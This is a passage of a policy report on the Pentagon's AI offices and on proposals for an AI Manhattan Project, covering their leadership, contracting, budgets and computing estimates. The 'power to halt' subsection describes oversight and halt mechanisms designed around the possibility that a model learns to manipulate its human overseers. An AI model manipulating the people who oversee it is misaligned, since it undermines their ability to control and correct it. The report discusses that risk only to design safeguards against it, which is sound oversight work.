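The centre took time to build a staff and had about 30 people on 31 December 2018, according to JAIC's *A Timeline of Transformation*. Other parts of the Pentagon had lent it people for up to six months at a time to cover its 27 founding posts, and the deputy director told auditors that the constant turnover would make the job difficult.

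The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) describes a central AI office that had no reliable list of the projects it had to coordinate. In 2019 the auditors asked 23 parts of the department to list their AI projects and compared the answers with a list that the Pentagon's cost analysts had begun a year earlier. Some projects on the older list had already ended. At an Air Force laboratory, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI, but the project's own manager said it was not. Congress had wanted a standard definition of AI by August 2019, and the Pentagon still had none in March 2020.

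The JAIC was more than fifteen months old when the deputy secretary formally named Shanahan the senior official for AI in October 2019. JAIC officials told the auditors that they had no authority to coordinate anyone before then.

The auditors also checked computer security at four parts of the department and two contractors, and found that they did not consistently enforce strong passwords or scan their networks for viruses. The auditors sent their recommendations to officials in the services and agencies because the JAIC did not run the networks.

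In *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019) at RAND, a think tank that works mainly for the US government, looked more closely at the centre's powers. They drew on 102 interviews with officials, companies and academics, and concluded that the JAIC could list the services' AI projects but could not stop one or redirect its money. They could not establish whether the centre could submit its own budget request through PPBE.

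General Shanahan had commissioned the study after Congress asked for one, and it recommended more power for his centre, which is a reason for some caution. But its main finding concerns formal powers, and anyone could check it against the memos.

Tarraf and colleagues offered two remedies. One was to give the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and staff. They thought this would probably need an act of Congress, but Congress had just handed purchasing powers back to the services. The other was to leave the services in charge but set up a strong AI office in each, and a joint council led by the JAIC's director, who would take disputes to the deputy secretary at least once a year.

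In the defence act for 2021, Congress made the director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) report to the deputy secretary, according to Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2021*. The act also gave the JAIC its own power to sign contracts, as C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon's AI center* (2020) notes. Until then, it had needed other agencies to buy for it. In 2020, for instance, the government's general purchasing agency awarded the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton a contract worth up to $800 million over five years on the JAIC's behalf.

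The section of the law reproduced in Wifcon's *Acquisition Authority of the Director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center* set narrow limits on the new power. The centre could commit no more than $75 million a year to new contracts, about the cost of Project Maven. The defence secretary had to give it at least ten people to handle purchasing, but only from the department's existing staff. The centre answered to another under secretary on purchasing matters, and the power was due to lapse on 1 October 2025.

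### The merger into the CDAO

In December 2021 a new deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, merged the JAIC with the chief data officer's staff, the Defense Digital Service (a group of software engineers) and the team behind Advana, a platform that collects the department's data for analysis. The new office, the CDAO, started work in February 2022 and reported directly to Hicks. Martell came from the ride-hailing company Lyft to run it.

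The CDAO had powers over policy, research and purchasing that normally belong to three under secretaries, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025). On paper, its head was the closest the Pentagon had to a single leader for AI.

The CDAO spent more than two years getting other offices to agree on its charter. Hicks wanted the charter by June 2022, but it was still a draft two years later, according to the DoD Inspector General's evaluation of the CDAO's AI governance (2024). Officials blamed the number of offices they had to consult and a shortage of staff to handle the paperwork. More than 60 official documents still named one of the four old offices as the owner, and the draft dealt with only six of those documents.

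Hicks had also made the CDAO responsible for "digital infrastructure", while the chief information officer was responsible for information systems. The two offices disagreed about what infrastructure meant, and each worried that the other was doing its work. The CDAO told the inspector general that the real obstacle was the department's division into silos. The inspector general replied that the evaluation had not gathered evidence on that point.

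The CDAO could reach a lot of data, but mostly in other people's systems. Advana draws on 437 of them. MeriTalk reports that a later audit found the CDAO had not put several required controls on the connections. The office also did not control most of the money. The Pentagon asked Congress for about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024 and again in 2025, and much of it went to the services and to research agencies.

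The CDAO's best result was CJADC2, a programme to bring data from all the services together for commanders. The office built the software alongside the people who would use it. Plumb, who ran the office in 2024, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon policy official, write in CFR that CJADC2 went from widespread criticism to a first usable version in eighteen months and was in use around the world six months later. Plumb is describing work she helped to lead. Even so, the programme reached users, which the office's efforts to set policy for everyone often failed to do.

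The CDAO took up generative AI, which writes text and code, through a task force in 2023 and then through a small unit called the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which appears on an organisation chart from CDAO (2025). In the summer of 2025 the CDAO signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, though OpenAI's started with about $2 million.

### Leadership, money or scope

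Maven had software in use within months, while the JAIC and the CDAO struggled for years to direct the services. A change of leader does not explain the difference, because General Shanahan led both Maven and the JAIC. Funding does not explain it either, because the JAIC soon had several times Maven's starting budget.

Access to the deputy secretary is a better candidate. Maven had it from the start, while the JAIC got it only after Congress stepped in. A monthly meeting with someone who can overrule a service must have helped. But the CDAO had the same access for three and a half years, and its charter still came out at least two years late. Access probably helps a leader most when they have a specific request, such as permission to connect a program to one type of drone by March.

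Scope is the explanation that best fits the evidence. Maven required little from the services. It added a tool to systems they already owned, analysts wanted it, and anybody could see whether it worked. The JAIC had to ask every service to report its projects, share its data and follow common standards, when most of the benefit would have gone to others. Services tend to guard their budgets and their freedom, and this gave them no reason to make an exception. CJADC2 supports the same explanation, because a central office with a broad remit did well there when it worked on one product for known users.

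The comparison has weaknesses. Maven was supporting a war, and experts had picked its problem because it was manageable. The comparison also rests on only a few cases. A department made up entirely of Mavens would struggle to agree on how to test AI software, since a small team rushing to deliver one product is unlikely to work that out for everyone else.

Maven's small budget may also have protected it, since $70 million was hardly worth a fight. A modern Manhattan Project on Chessen and Martell's scale would cost more than a thousand times as much every year. Like Maven, it would have one product, and it would need little from the services while training a model. But the services would notice at once if the money came out of the Pentagon's existing budget.

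### The move of August 2025

On 14 August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, placed the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* reported that Michael's office would take over "authority, direction, and control". Feinberg gave Michael 60 days to write an AI strategy and 120 days to recommend what to do with Advana and the Maven Smart System, a later product of Maven that the CDAO was running.

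The Pentagon argued that AI research and AI use belonged together. CDAO (2025) said the move would accelerate the department's adoption of AI. An official told Breaking Defense that it would add no layers of review and would make it possible to deliver AI "from laboratory to battlefield". If the engineers who build a tool and the people who distribute it have the same boss, that boss can settle disagreements between them without referring them higher up.

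General Shanahan, by then retired, thought the move signalled to the forces that AI was not a priority. He also worried about the CDAO's links to the commands that fight wars, which Feinberg's memo did not mention. Plumb and Horowitz argued for the Council on Foreign Relations that AI tools would now have to go through the ordinary budget and administrative process, which had slowed them before. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion".

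The research service also cites the Defense Innovation Unit as a precedent. This Pentagon office, which buys technology from commercial companies, once reported to the research under secretary too. Senior officials reportedly said this had reduced its influence, and Congress later made its director report directly to the defence secretary.

Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the move could succeed if AI had already spread far enough in the services to keep going without a "super-empowered" central office. A former official, speaking anonymously, welcomed the move if it meant that AI was becoming normal, but doubted that a research office was the right place to speed up its use. Tarraf and colleagues had heard from companies that a central AI team should eventually dissolve as the rest of the organisation learns to do the work. In 2019 they expected this to take the Pentagon ten years or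 more.

Michael told Vincent in December 2025 that ordinary people could not easily buy AI when the CDAO began, but that four companies were now investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it. The office's job was to get their models to the Pentagon's three million users. He also had to rebuild its staff, because many senior and technical people had left during the administration's cuts to the federal workforce. He and his team set aside time every Tuesday to email, call and interview candidates.

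The move went better at first than Michael's critics had expected. GenAI.mil, a tool for office work, opened four months later, so the new arrangement did not hold it up. Its launch is little evidence about the tools for commanders that worried Shanahan. The critics' argument also has a gap, because the CDAO had not gained control over the services in its years under the deputy secretary. Shanahan and Plumb had both run the office or its predecessor, and former heads seldom recommend moving their old office down the hierarchy.

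### Whether reorganising is the problem

John Ferrari, a retired general, would probably have opposed both arrangements. In *3 steps towards fixing the acquisition insanity at the Pentagon*, a 2024 article about purchasing in general, he wrote that the department usually responds to a problem by creating another office, which he compared to moving deck chairs on the *Titanic*. In his view, small companies cannot sell to the Pentagon because of how it buys, and a new office does not change that. He wanted to return purchasing to the uniformed services, adopt the budget reforms that the Commission on PPBE Reform had proposed, and ban joint programmes.

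The record of the AI offices gives him some support. The Pentagon set up the JAIC in 2018, changed whom it reported to in 2021, merged it into the CDAO in 2022 and changed whom the CDAO reported to in 2025. Feinberg's memo also ordered a revision of the CDAO's charter, which was still a draft in June 2024 and so had been final for fourteen months at most. GAO had asked the Pentagon for department-wide guidance on buying AI, and by May 2025 the CDAO had only partly supplied it.

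But Maven was a new organisation too, and it worked. Ferrari's ban on joint programmes would also rule out a product like CJADC2, which exists because the services could not share data on their own. His argument is strongest against reorganisations that change who an office reports to but not its powers, which describes the 2025 move fairly well.

### France, Israel and Britain

France set up a Ministerial Agency for Defence AI (AMIAD) in May 2024. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, a defence engineer who had worked at Google, answers directly to the armed forces minister. The agency planned for a budget of about €300 million a year and about 300 staff.

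AMIAD's budget is more than 0.5% of French defence spending, whereas the JAIC's budget in 2020 was about 0.03% of the Pentagon's. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because AMIAD's budget covers work that the American services pay for themselves. Unlike the CDAO, AMIAD has its own classified supercomputer for AI, which the ministry opened near Paris in 2025. France's armaments directorate still controls weapons purchases, so AMIAD needs its cooperation to put AI into a ship or an aircraft.

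Israel's defence ministry announced an AI and Autonomy Administration in January 2025. It belongs to the ministry's research and development directorate, then led by Daniel Gold, who helped create the Iron Dome missile defence system. The CDAO has had a similar place in the Pentagon since August 2025. The directorate can fund development by companies and universities, but a separate part of the ministry buys equipment in quantity. The ministry has said little publicly about the administration's budget or staff, and the administration is too new to show whether it works well inside a research directorate.

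Britain gave its central body the least power. The Defence AI Centre, which started work in 2022, brings together specialists from the defence ministry's digital, science and equipment organisations. It advises the services and runs some projects, but the services keep their own programmes and budgets. In January 2025 a House of Commons defence sub-committee found that the ministry was doing less on AI than its statements suggested.

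### Who trains the models

None of these central offices trains a frontier model. Maven trained software to recognise objects in video, which takes far less computing power than training a general-purpose model. The CDAO bought access to commercial general-purpose models, and in December 2025 Michael said the department was "just catching up" with the companies. AMIAD can use its supercomputer to adapt models to secret data and run them, but the French ministry turned to a company, Mistral, for general-purpose models and announced a framework agreement with it in January 2026.

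The closest to an exception is an Israeli project outside the country's new administration. In March 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, the army's electronic intelligence unit, had been training a large language model on Arabic it had intercepted, much of it from Palestinians' private calls and messages. The unit wanted a model that understood spoken dialects, which commercial models handled badly. Reservists from large technology companies, called up after the Hamas attack of October 2023, helped with the work. Human-rights researchers objected to using private conversations.

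An officer who worked on Unit 8200's model put its training data at about 100 billion words. Meta's Llama 3, a commercial model from 2024, was trained on roughly a hundred times as much text, about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Unit 8200 could build its model because it had data that no company had, a narrow purpose, and the power to call up engineers from industry, whom a defence ministry would have to hire in peacetime.

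## 2024 to 2026: the proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

Most people who have called for an AI Manhattan Project since 2024 do not want a defence ministry to build the models itself. Of seven American proposals with enough detail to compare, none puts the whole project under one person who answers to the defence secretary. Two still make it a military project. One is Aschenbrenner's forecast, and the other is a think tank memo that proposes putting a general in charge. The others give the Pentagon a smaller part, put the project in another department or leave open which department would run it.

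### Companies as defence contractors

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, whether people liked it or not. He also argued for this project, which he called "The Project", as the only sane option.

He expected the Pentagon to deal with AI companies roughly as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which build aircraft to its orders. The leading AI companies would agree, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies would still be allowed to possess more than contractors in the nuclear weapons programme, who make components but may never possess a finished bomb. Once the most dangerous period had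 passed, they could sell civilian versions of the technology, as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

He thought that no private company could keep Chinese spies out, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what he expected to be the world's most powerful weapon. He also thought that rival companies would race each other through the riskiest stage, while a single project with a lead over China could use a few months of that lead to make its models safe. He was "not confident" that a government would do this well, but he thought the alternative was worse.

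He wrote little about how the project would be organised. He said that whoever took charge would have "a hell of a task", which implies one leader, but not whether that person should be a soldier or a civilian. He suggested that the Senate should confirm the key officials, because even the vice president had not known about Groves's project.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions as of 21 May 2026, concluded that most of his predictions about technology were holding up but most about politics were not. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. His deadlines run to 2028, so he could still be right. But he assumed that frighteningly capable AI would push officials into a government project, and two years of rapid progress have not yet done so.

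Kwon and Jensen's CSIS essay proposes a supporting role for the Army. It would speed up contracts for data centres and power plants, and call up the Reserve and the National Guard for short periods of construction work. It would also form joint teams of counterintelligence agents, signals analysts, data scientists and network defenders to help companies understand how foreign spies might get in. These teams would have to work with the FBI and civilian agencies, and within the rules that limit military spying on Americans. Kwon is the Army's director of strategic operations, so the essay is partly a general's bid for a role for his own service. The Army could do most of what the essay suggests without a national project.

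### Two ways to buy faster

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made an AGI programme the first of its ten key recommendations, and all twelve commissioners voted for the report. The recommendation, about 130 words long, does not specify a host, leader or sum of money. It does call on Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and to direct the defence secretary to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating.

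The DX rating is part of the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules the government uses under the Defense Production Act to move its orders up a supplier's queue. Most Pentagon contracts carry the ordinary rating, DO, which puts them ahead of all commercial orders. DX orders go ahead of DO orders as well. A company can refuse a rated order only in a few cases, such as when the buyer will not meet its normal terms of sale. If it accepts the order, it has to put the same rating on the orders it places with its own suppliers, so a DX order for computers becomes a DX order for the chips, cables and cooling pumps inside them.

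Suppose a chipmaker has 100,000 AI chips to deliver in March. It owes 90,000 to a cloud company and 10,000 to the Air Force under a DO rating. A military AI project then orders 40,000 under a DX rating. The project gets its 40,000, the Air Force gets its 10,000, and the cloud company gets 50,000 and waits for the other 40,000. The DX rating does not increase the number of chips made, and the project still has to pay for its share.

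The defence secretary normally gives a DX rating to a whole programme, such as the Trident missile or, in 2007, the MRAP trucks, and keeps the list short. The commission wanted the rating for a class of goods. If every order for AI chips had a DX rating, suppliers would fill those orders by required delivery date, and the project would have no priority over other buyers. The secretary could avoid this by rating only the project's own orders. That needs no new law, so it could happen sooner than anything else the commission asked for.

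The rating can make Nvidia, which designs AI chips, fill the Pentagon's orders first, but it has no force over factories abroad. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the AI security company Gladstone AI, point out that most manufacturing and packaging of AI chips happens in Taiwan. Data centre operators also told them that some components have no supplier outside China.

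Multiyear contracts give a firmer commitment to a company that has to borrow billions for a building. Officials normally cannot promise money that Congress has not voted, so a long contract usually consists of one firm year followed by options that the government can decline without paying. Under a multiyear contract, the Pentagon commits to buying up to five years' worth. Congress still votes the money each year, but if it stops, the government owes the company a cancellation payment, up to a ceiling set in the contract.

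A company might build a data centre for $10 billion, with the government agreeing to pay it $2.5 billion a year for five years. If Congress stopped the funding after two years, an ordinary contract would leave the company with the building and $5 billion in payments. A multiyear contract with a cancellation ceiling of $4 billion could raise the total to $9 billion, which would make a bank much more willing to lend.

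For weapons, the law allows multiyear contracts only if they will save significant money, the military's need is likely to stay the same and the design is stable. Congress must also specifically approve each very large contract. Submarines can meet these conditions, but a frontier model has no stable design. Congress would have to waive the usual conditions or limit the contracts to things that change more slowly, such as buildings, power plants and general computing capacity. Either way, it would commit money that later legislators might want for something else.

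### A general on a military base

The proposal closest to Groves's arrangement is *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo that the Special Competitive Studies Project wrote for President-elect Trump's transition team in January 2025. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, founded this Washington think tank. The memo proposes a world-class computing cluster for AGI on a military base in the Washington region. A general would lead the project, and the president's AI adviser, or "czar", would oversee it. The think tank argued that a base would give the government ready access to the results and speed up permits and construction.

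The cluster would be one of several AGI projects running in parallel. The memo's reason is that AGI, unlike the space race, is "not a pure hardware game", so the country can afford more than one attempt. This reasoning was already doubtful when the memo came out. Harris and Harris cite forecasts that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, most of it related to AI.

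To start the projects, the president would set up a six-month steering committee modelled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, through which Vannevar Bush organised early wartime science. Money would come through new federal funds and an infrastructure bank that could make cheap loans, guarantee other lenders' loans and buy shares in projects. The memo also proposes that the National Security Council prepare ways to destroy or delay AGI systems that other countries turn against the United States.

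The general would work on a Pentagon base and take direction from the White House. The memo does not specify who would sign the contracts, so it is unclear whether the general would have the powers Groves had.

The think tank cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped bring Covid vaccines to the public before the end of 2020, as its model for having a general in charge. But Warp Speed had two leaders: General Gustave Perna ran operations, and Moncef Slaoui, a former drug company executive, led the science. Companies developed and owned the vaccines. The government's most important tool was a promise to buy hundreds of millions of doses before anybody knew whether they would work, which assured vaccine makers of sales much as a multiyear contract would assure the builder of a data centre.

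*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner article by the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye, borrows the looser features of the vaccine programme. AI companies would stay private, while the government would define the goal, write the tests, coordinate computing power, protect companies from spies and pay for a few ambitious projects in public laboratories and start-ups. Laye drew on a forecasting workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts doubted that the government could manage AI development directly, as it had managed the major Cold War projects.

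Laye's goal is an AI system that can compress ten years of progress in AI research into one. A procurement officer would find this easier to work with than the commission's definition of AGI because it contains a number, though people would argue about what counts as ten years of progress. Laye was "certain" that the right coordination would produce such a system within a year, but gave no evidence.

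### The case for the Energy Department

Harris and Harris spent twelve months interviewing more than a hundred specialists, and asked officials from dozens of departments and agencies who should own a national superintelligence project. They concluded that if one department oversaw it, the Energy Department would probably have to do so. It has long experience with supercomputers, though little with the kind used to train AI models, and it understands energy supply, security and the control of nuclear technology. It can also sustain bigger projects than DARPA can. The Pentagon would help through DARPA, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

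Even so, most of the specialists they asked, including some inside the government, thought the department would run such a project badly from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit it to supervising at a high level and closely monitoring security, control of the models, and the chain of command, while companies did the building.

Under the same division, investors would keep funding work to make models more capable, in return for a share of the profits from any model the project could safely sell. Public money would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Harris and Harris want this to be "no-year" money, which stays available until spent, so that a continuing resolution could not freeze the project each autumn. Congress rarely grants such money because doing so weakens its control over the department. Harris and Harris suspect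 that by the time a demonstration was alarming enough to make legislators fund the whole project, it would be too late to build it securely.

Nobody Harris and Harris interviewed thought that the United States could hide a superintelligence project, because its power use would reveal it. Groves could keep a city in Tennessee secret, but the leader of an AI project would have to assume that China knew about the site from the start. Harris and Harris therefore want new data centres far from cities. Several teams studying whether an existing data centre could be brought up to the necessary standard had tentatively concluded that it could not. In one case that Harris and Harris describe, an attacker with $20,000 could disable a facility worth billions for six months, although the owner could prevent this for a few hundred thousand dollars.

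They also think defensive measures alone would fail, so a counterintelligence team would have to look for spies and act against them abroad as well as at home. Others have proposed improving security without a national project. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants a national sprint to reach "Security Level 5", the highest grade in its scheme for protecting AI systems.

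Many of the strongest claims in *America's Superintelligence Project* come from unnamed sources, and whole passages of the published version are redacted. Readers cannot check, for example, its claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Its reasoning about departments and budgets rests on public facts and is easier to judge.

### A laboratory under state control

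Companies could still withdraw from most of these arrangements, or argue about how the government uses their models, as Anthropic did. Michael Esparza proposes a "sovereign" capability to end the government's dependence on them. He compares its reliance on four private companies with its reliance on a few strategic suppliers during the Cold War. Under his proposal, the government would direct and fund the work and decide where to use the models.

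Esparza's first recommendation is a federally funded research and development centre for frontier AI. Such centres do long-term work for a government department, but a university, company or non-profit runs them, so they can pay more than the civil service. Los Alamos is one today, and so is the Aerospace Corporation, which the Air Force set up to supervise its missile contractors. The government can also legally give them work without a competition, which would remove the main opportunity for a bid protest. Harris and Harris mention that a group of these centres could supervise their own project.

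Esparza also wants the intelligence agencies to have their own capability for the most sensitive work, and a partnership in which companies carry out some projects on the government's terms. That makes three separate organisations, and it is unclear who would settle disputes between them. He thinks the government could carry out his recommendations within one administration, but a Pentagon office can wait twenty months for funding alone, which is more than 40% of a presidential term.

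*The National Security Case for Public AI*, an earlier position paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes that the government own and run some cloud infrastructure, data and model development, and regulate private AI companies somewhat like public utilities. It does not propose a single military project.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Goal | Host | Leader | Money | Contracting power | Companies | Security |
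|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence before China | Joint venture working with the Pentagon | One person, post unspecified | Trillions from Congress | Like existing defence contracts | Merge and build the models | Secure site, strict vetting |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | AGI before China | Open | Not stated | From Congress, no sum given | Multiyear contracts and DX rating | Receive the contracts | Not covered |
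| Special Competitive Studies Project | AGI for national security | Military base, White House oversight | A general | New federal funds and a bank | Not stated | Role still to be settled | Protection of models, options to attack rivals |
| Harris and Harris | Lasting lead in superintelligence | Energy Department | Not stated | Investors, plus no-year public money | Partnership with companies | Build the models | New remote sites, offensive counterintelligence |
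| CSIS | Infrastructure for American AI | No single host, Army in support | None | Mostly private | Army speeds up contracts | Build the models and most sites | Joint counterintelligence and cyber teams |
| Washington Examiner | Tenfold faster AI research | Open | Not stated | Public money for a few projects | Not stated | Stay private | Government help against spies |
| Esparza | AI under state control | Research centre and intelligence agencies | Not stated | Government | Government sets the terms | Carry out some of the work | Most sensitive work inside the agencies |

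Only the Special Competitive Studies Project says what kind of person should lead. The proposals are most alike on security and differ most on who pays.

### What a Pentagon project would consist of

No single proposal covers all the parts that a project inside the Pentagon would need, so the table below brings them together. "Proposed" means a named source recommends the part, and "inferred" means the part comes from an earlier programme.

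| Part | What it would be | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Director | A general or a civilian who controls the budget, contracts and hiring | A general: proposed by the Special Competitive Studies Project. The powers: inferred from Groves |
| Superior | The defence secretary | Inferred from Raborn, who answered to the Navy secretary, and from Maven |
| Governing board | Three or four senior officials | Inferred from Groves's Military Policy Committee |
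| Scientific head | A researcher who runs the technical work under the director | Inferred from Oppenheimer and from Warp Speed |
| Computing sites | New data centres on remote military land | Military land: proposed by the Special Competitive Studies Project. Remote sites: proposed by Harris and Harris |
| Contractor laboratories | AI companies in a joint venture, with multiyear contracts | Proposed by Aschenbrenner and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission |
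| Security office | Vetting, network defence and counterintelligence at every site | Proposed by Harris and Harris and CSIS |
| Safety authority | A civilian board that can stop training or use of a model | Proposed by Hastings-Woodhouse |
| Reports to Congress | Senate-confirmed officials and a special inspector general | Proposed by Aschenbrenner and Hastings-Woodhouse |
| Fixed term | Up to eight years for the director | Inferred from the rules for Rickover's successors |
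| Closing date | A day on which the project's powers lapse | Inferred from the JAIC's contracting power |

The first difficulty is deciding who the director should report to. If the White House's AI adviser oversaw a general whose money came through the Pentagon, the general would answer to both, and each could blame the other for a refusal. Putting the defence secretary in sole charge avoids that, but a secretary has little time, so the project would probably need a small board like the one that oversaw Groves. The director might also need a second post in the Energy Department, as Rickover had at the Atomic Energy Commission, because that department owns the national laboratories.

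The scientific head would probably come from one of the AI companies and might own shares in it. Warp Speed had this problem with Slaoui, who worked as a contractor, kept his shares in his former employer, GlaxoSmithKline, and drew complaints from members of Congress. A scientific head who preferred his old company's methods would also annoy that company's rivals in the joint venture, much as Ramo-Wooldridge annoyed Schriever's other contractors. Employing the head through an independent research centre of the kind Esparza describes would reduce these conflicts, if the centre could attract someone good enough.

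The contracts would have to settle who decides how the government may use the models. Aschenbrenner and the commission both skip this question, but Pentagon lawyers probably won't after the Anthropic dispute. Under Esparza's proposal, the government decides. A company that objected to a particular use would then have to refuse at the start or accept whatever came later.

#### The power to halt

Hastings-Woodhouse describes the safety authority in the most detail. She examines the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates its five expert members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to one party. The Energy Department must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. She wants an AI board whose expert members are appointed in a similar way but whose decisions bind the project, as the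 Nuclear Regulatory Commission's decisions bind civilian nuclear plants. Congress would have to pass a law to give the AI board that power.

Her board would vote before the main training of a model starts, after it ends, before the project's own staff use the model, and whenever they want to give it more access to data or computers. At each vote, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The teams could continue only if more than a simple majority approved.

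Between these votes, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run by calling the duty officer. Senior staff would take turns as duty officer and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might have to justify it in writing within the hour, and longer pauses would need approval from higher up, and ultimately from the board. The president could also order a halt, but only through the duty officer, because the data centre would have no outside connection through which to switch it off.

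She acknowledges that a spy or a disgruntled employee could use this power to sabotage the project. As an alternative, she suggests letting staff request a pause that a review team must consider quickly, which would reduce the risk of sabotage but take longer in a real emergency.

Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy to others. The board would have no say over the director's money, staff or choice of companies, so the director would still be a single leader in most respects. She doubts that anyone can yet write a watertight safety case for very advanced models and concludes that pauses are likely. The commission's programme is "dedicated to racing", so a pause ordered by the board would conflict with the director's goal.

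Harris and Harris also want the ability to stop the project if it suffers a serious security breach, if the models prove too hard to control or if oversight starts to fail. They say overseers should talk directly to the researchers, because some companies' policy staff filter what the government hears. They also say nobody on the project should be able to use a model alone once it becomes very persuasive.

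#### Congress and the end of the project

The Senate-confirmed officials in Aschenbrenner's proposal would already put the project under more scrutiny than Groves faced from seven or eight legislators. Hastings-Woodhouse would add a special inspector general, like the one Congress created to oversee spending on Afghanistan's reconstruction, and give the office technical staff. The Pentagon's existing inspector general reports to Congress twice a year and publishes what secrecy rules allow, but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the office has the expertise to examine the safety of AI models.

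An eight-year term would let the director outlast a president, as Rickover's successors can. Eight years is also a long time in a field where the leading models change within months, and a government that chose badly at the start might find the director hard to remove. An AI director with a single superior would be easier to dismiss than the Navy's reactor chief, who answers to two departments, so the fixed term would protect him less.

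The Manhattan Project ended soon after the war did. An AI project has no such end point, because its staff can always argue for one more model. Congress could set a date on which the director's power to sign contracts lapses, as it did for the JAIC. Legislators who wanted the project to continue would have to vote to renew it.

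## Money, computing power and people: what a project could draw on in 2026

An AI project with a director, a board and a closing date would still need computers and people who know how to train models on them, and private companies have most of both. The director could hire the companies' staff, sign contracts with the companies, or force the companies to work for the project. In 2026 the Pentagon recruited engineers, bought models from several companies and threatened to force one company to supply its models on the Pentagon's terms.

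### What $122 billion would buy

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that the Manhattan Project's peak share of American output, 0.4%, would be about $122 billion a year today. That is somewhat more than Chessen and Martell's round figure of $100 billion. The Apollo programme's peak share of about 0.8% would be $244 billion a year.

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, then estimated how much computing power such sums could buy. They started from Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 22 billion operations per second for every dollar it costs. If a project spent one year's $122 billion on H100s and ran them all for 100 days, it would get

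$122 billion × 22 billion operations per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^28 operations

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, so the project could do about 1,100 times as much.

That line of arithmetic is too generous. Berg and Ho set aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware, and they assume that chips in a real training run reach only 40% of their rated speed. Against that, engineers can double the speed by calculating with less precise numbers. Together these corrections give

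0.8 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.64

which brings the total down to about 1.5 × 10^28. Berg and Ho's own result from this method is higher, at 1.2 × 10^29, because they assume that the project spends Apollo's share for three years while chips improve by 30% a year.

The corrected sum still leaves out salaries and the experiments that companies run before training a large model. Berg and Ho note that these test runs also take time, which may be one reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. They also set aside the potentially large effect of the project's own orders on chip prices.

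Berg and Ho were less worried about electricity. Their second estimate, based on Nvidia's sales, was that the project could have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. These would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power plants of that size have usually taken about five years to build, but companies had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and Berg and Ho thought the government could direct enough of it to one place. Their main conclusion was that the project could finish a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. Nobody has started such a project, so that date is no longer realistic.

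Newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Nvidia does not publish list prices, but analysts have estimated that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, costs $3 million to $4 million. At that price, the chips provide 45 to 60 billion operations per second per dollar, two to three times the H100 figure. With these figures, the one-line sum would give 4.7 to 6.3 × 10^28 operations. Private companies can buy the same chips, though, so the improvement does not help the project catch up with them.

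### What the companies already spend

Early in 2026 Amazon told investors it expected to spend about $200 billion on capital projects that year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Most of this money pays for AI data centres, though Amazon's figure also covers warehouses. Anthropic, a newer company, raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the most any company has raised that way, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

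The Pentagon's own plans are much smaller, although they have grown quickly. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, reports a request of $29.5 billion in the 2027 financial year for the "AI Arsenal" initiative, which would fund government-owned supercomputers and secure data centres. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, in *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры*, found a total of $46 billion in the budget documents. That total includes the same $29.5 billion, plus $12.3 billion for building and upgrading data centres and $4.2 billion for related equipment.

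| Sum | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| One year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of output | 122 |
| One year at Apollo's peak share | 244 |
| Capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned for 2026 | About 490 to 520 |
| Anthropic's share sale, November 2026 | 81 |
| The Pentagon's research account, 2025 | About 140 |
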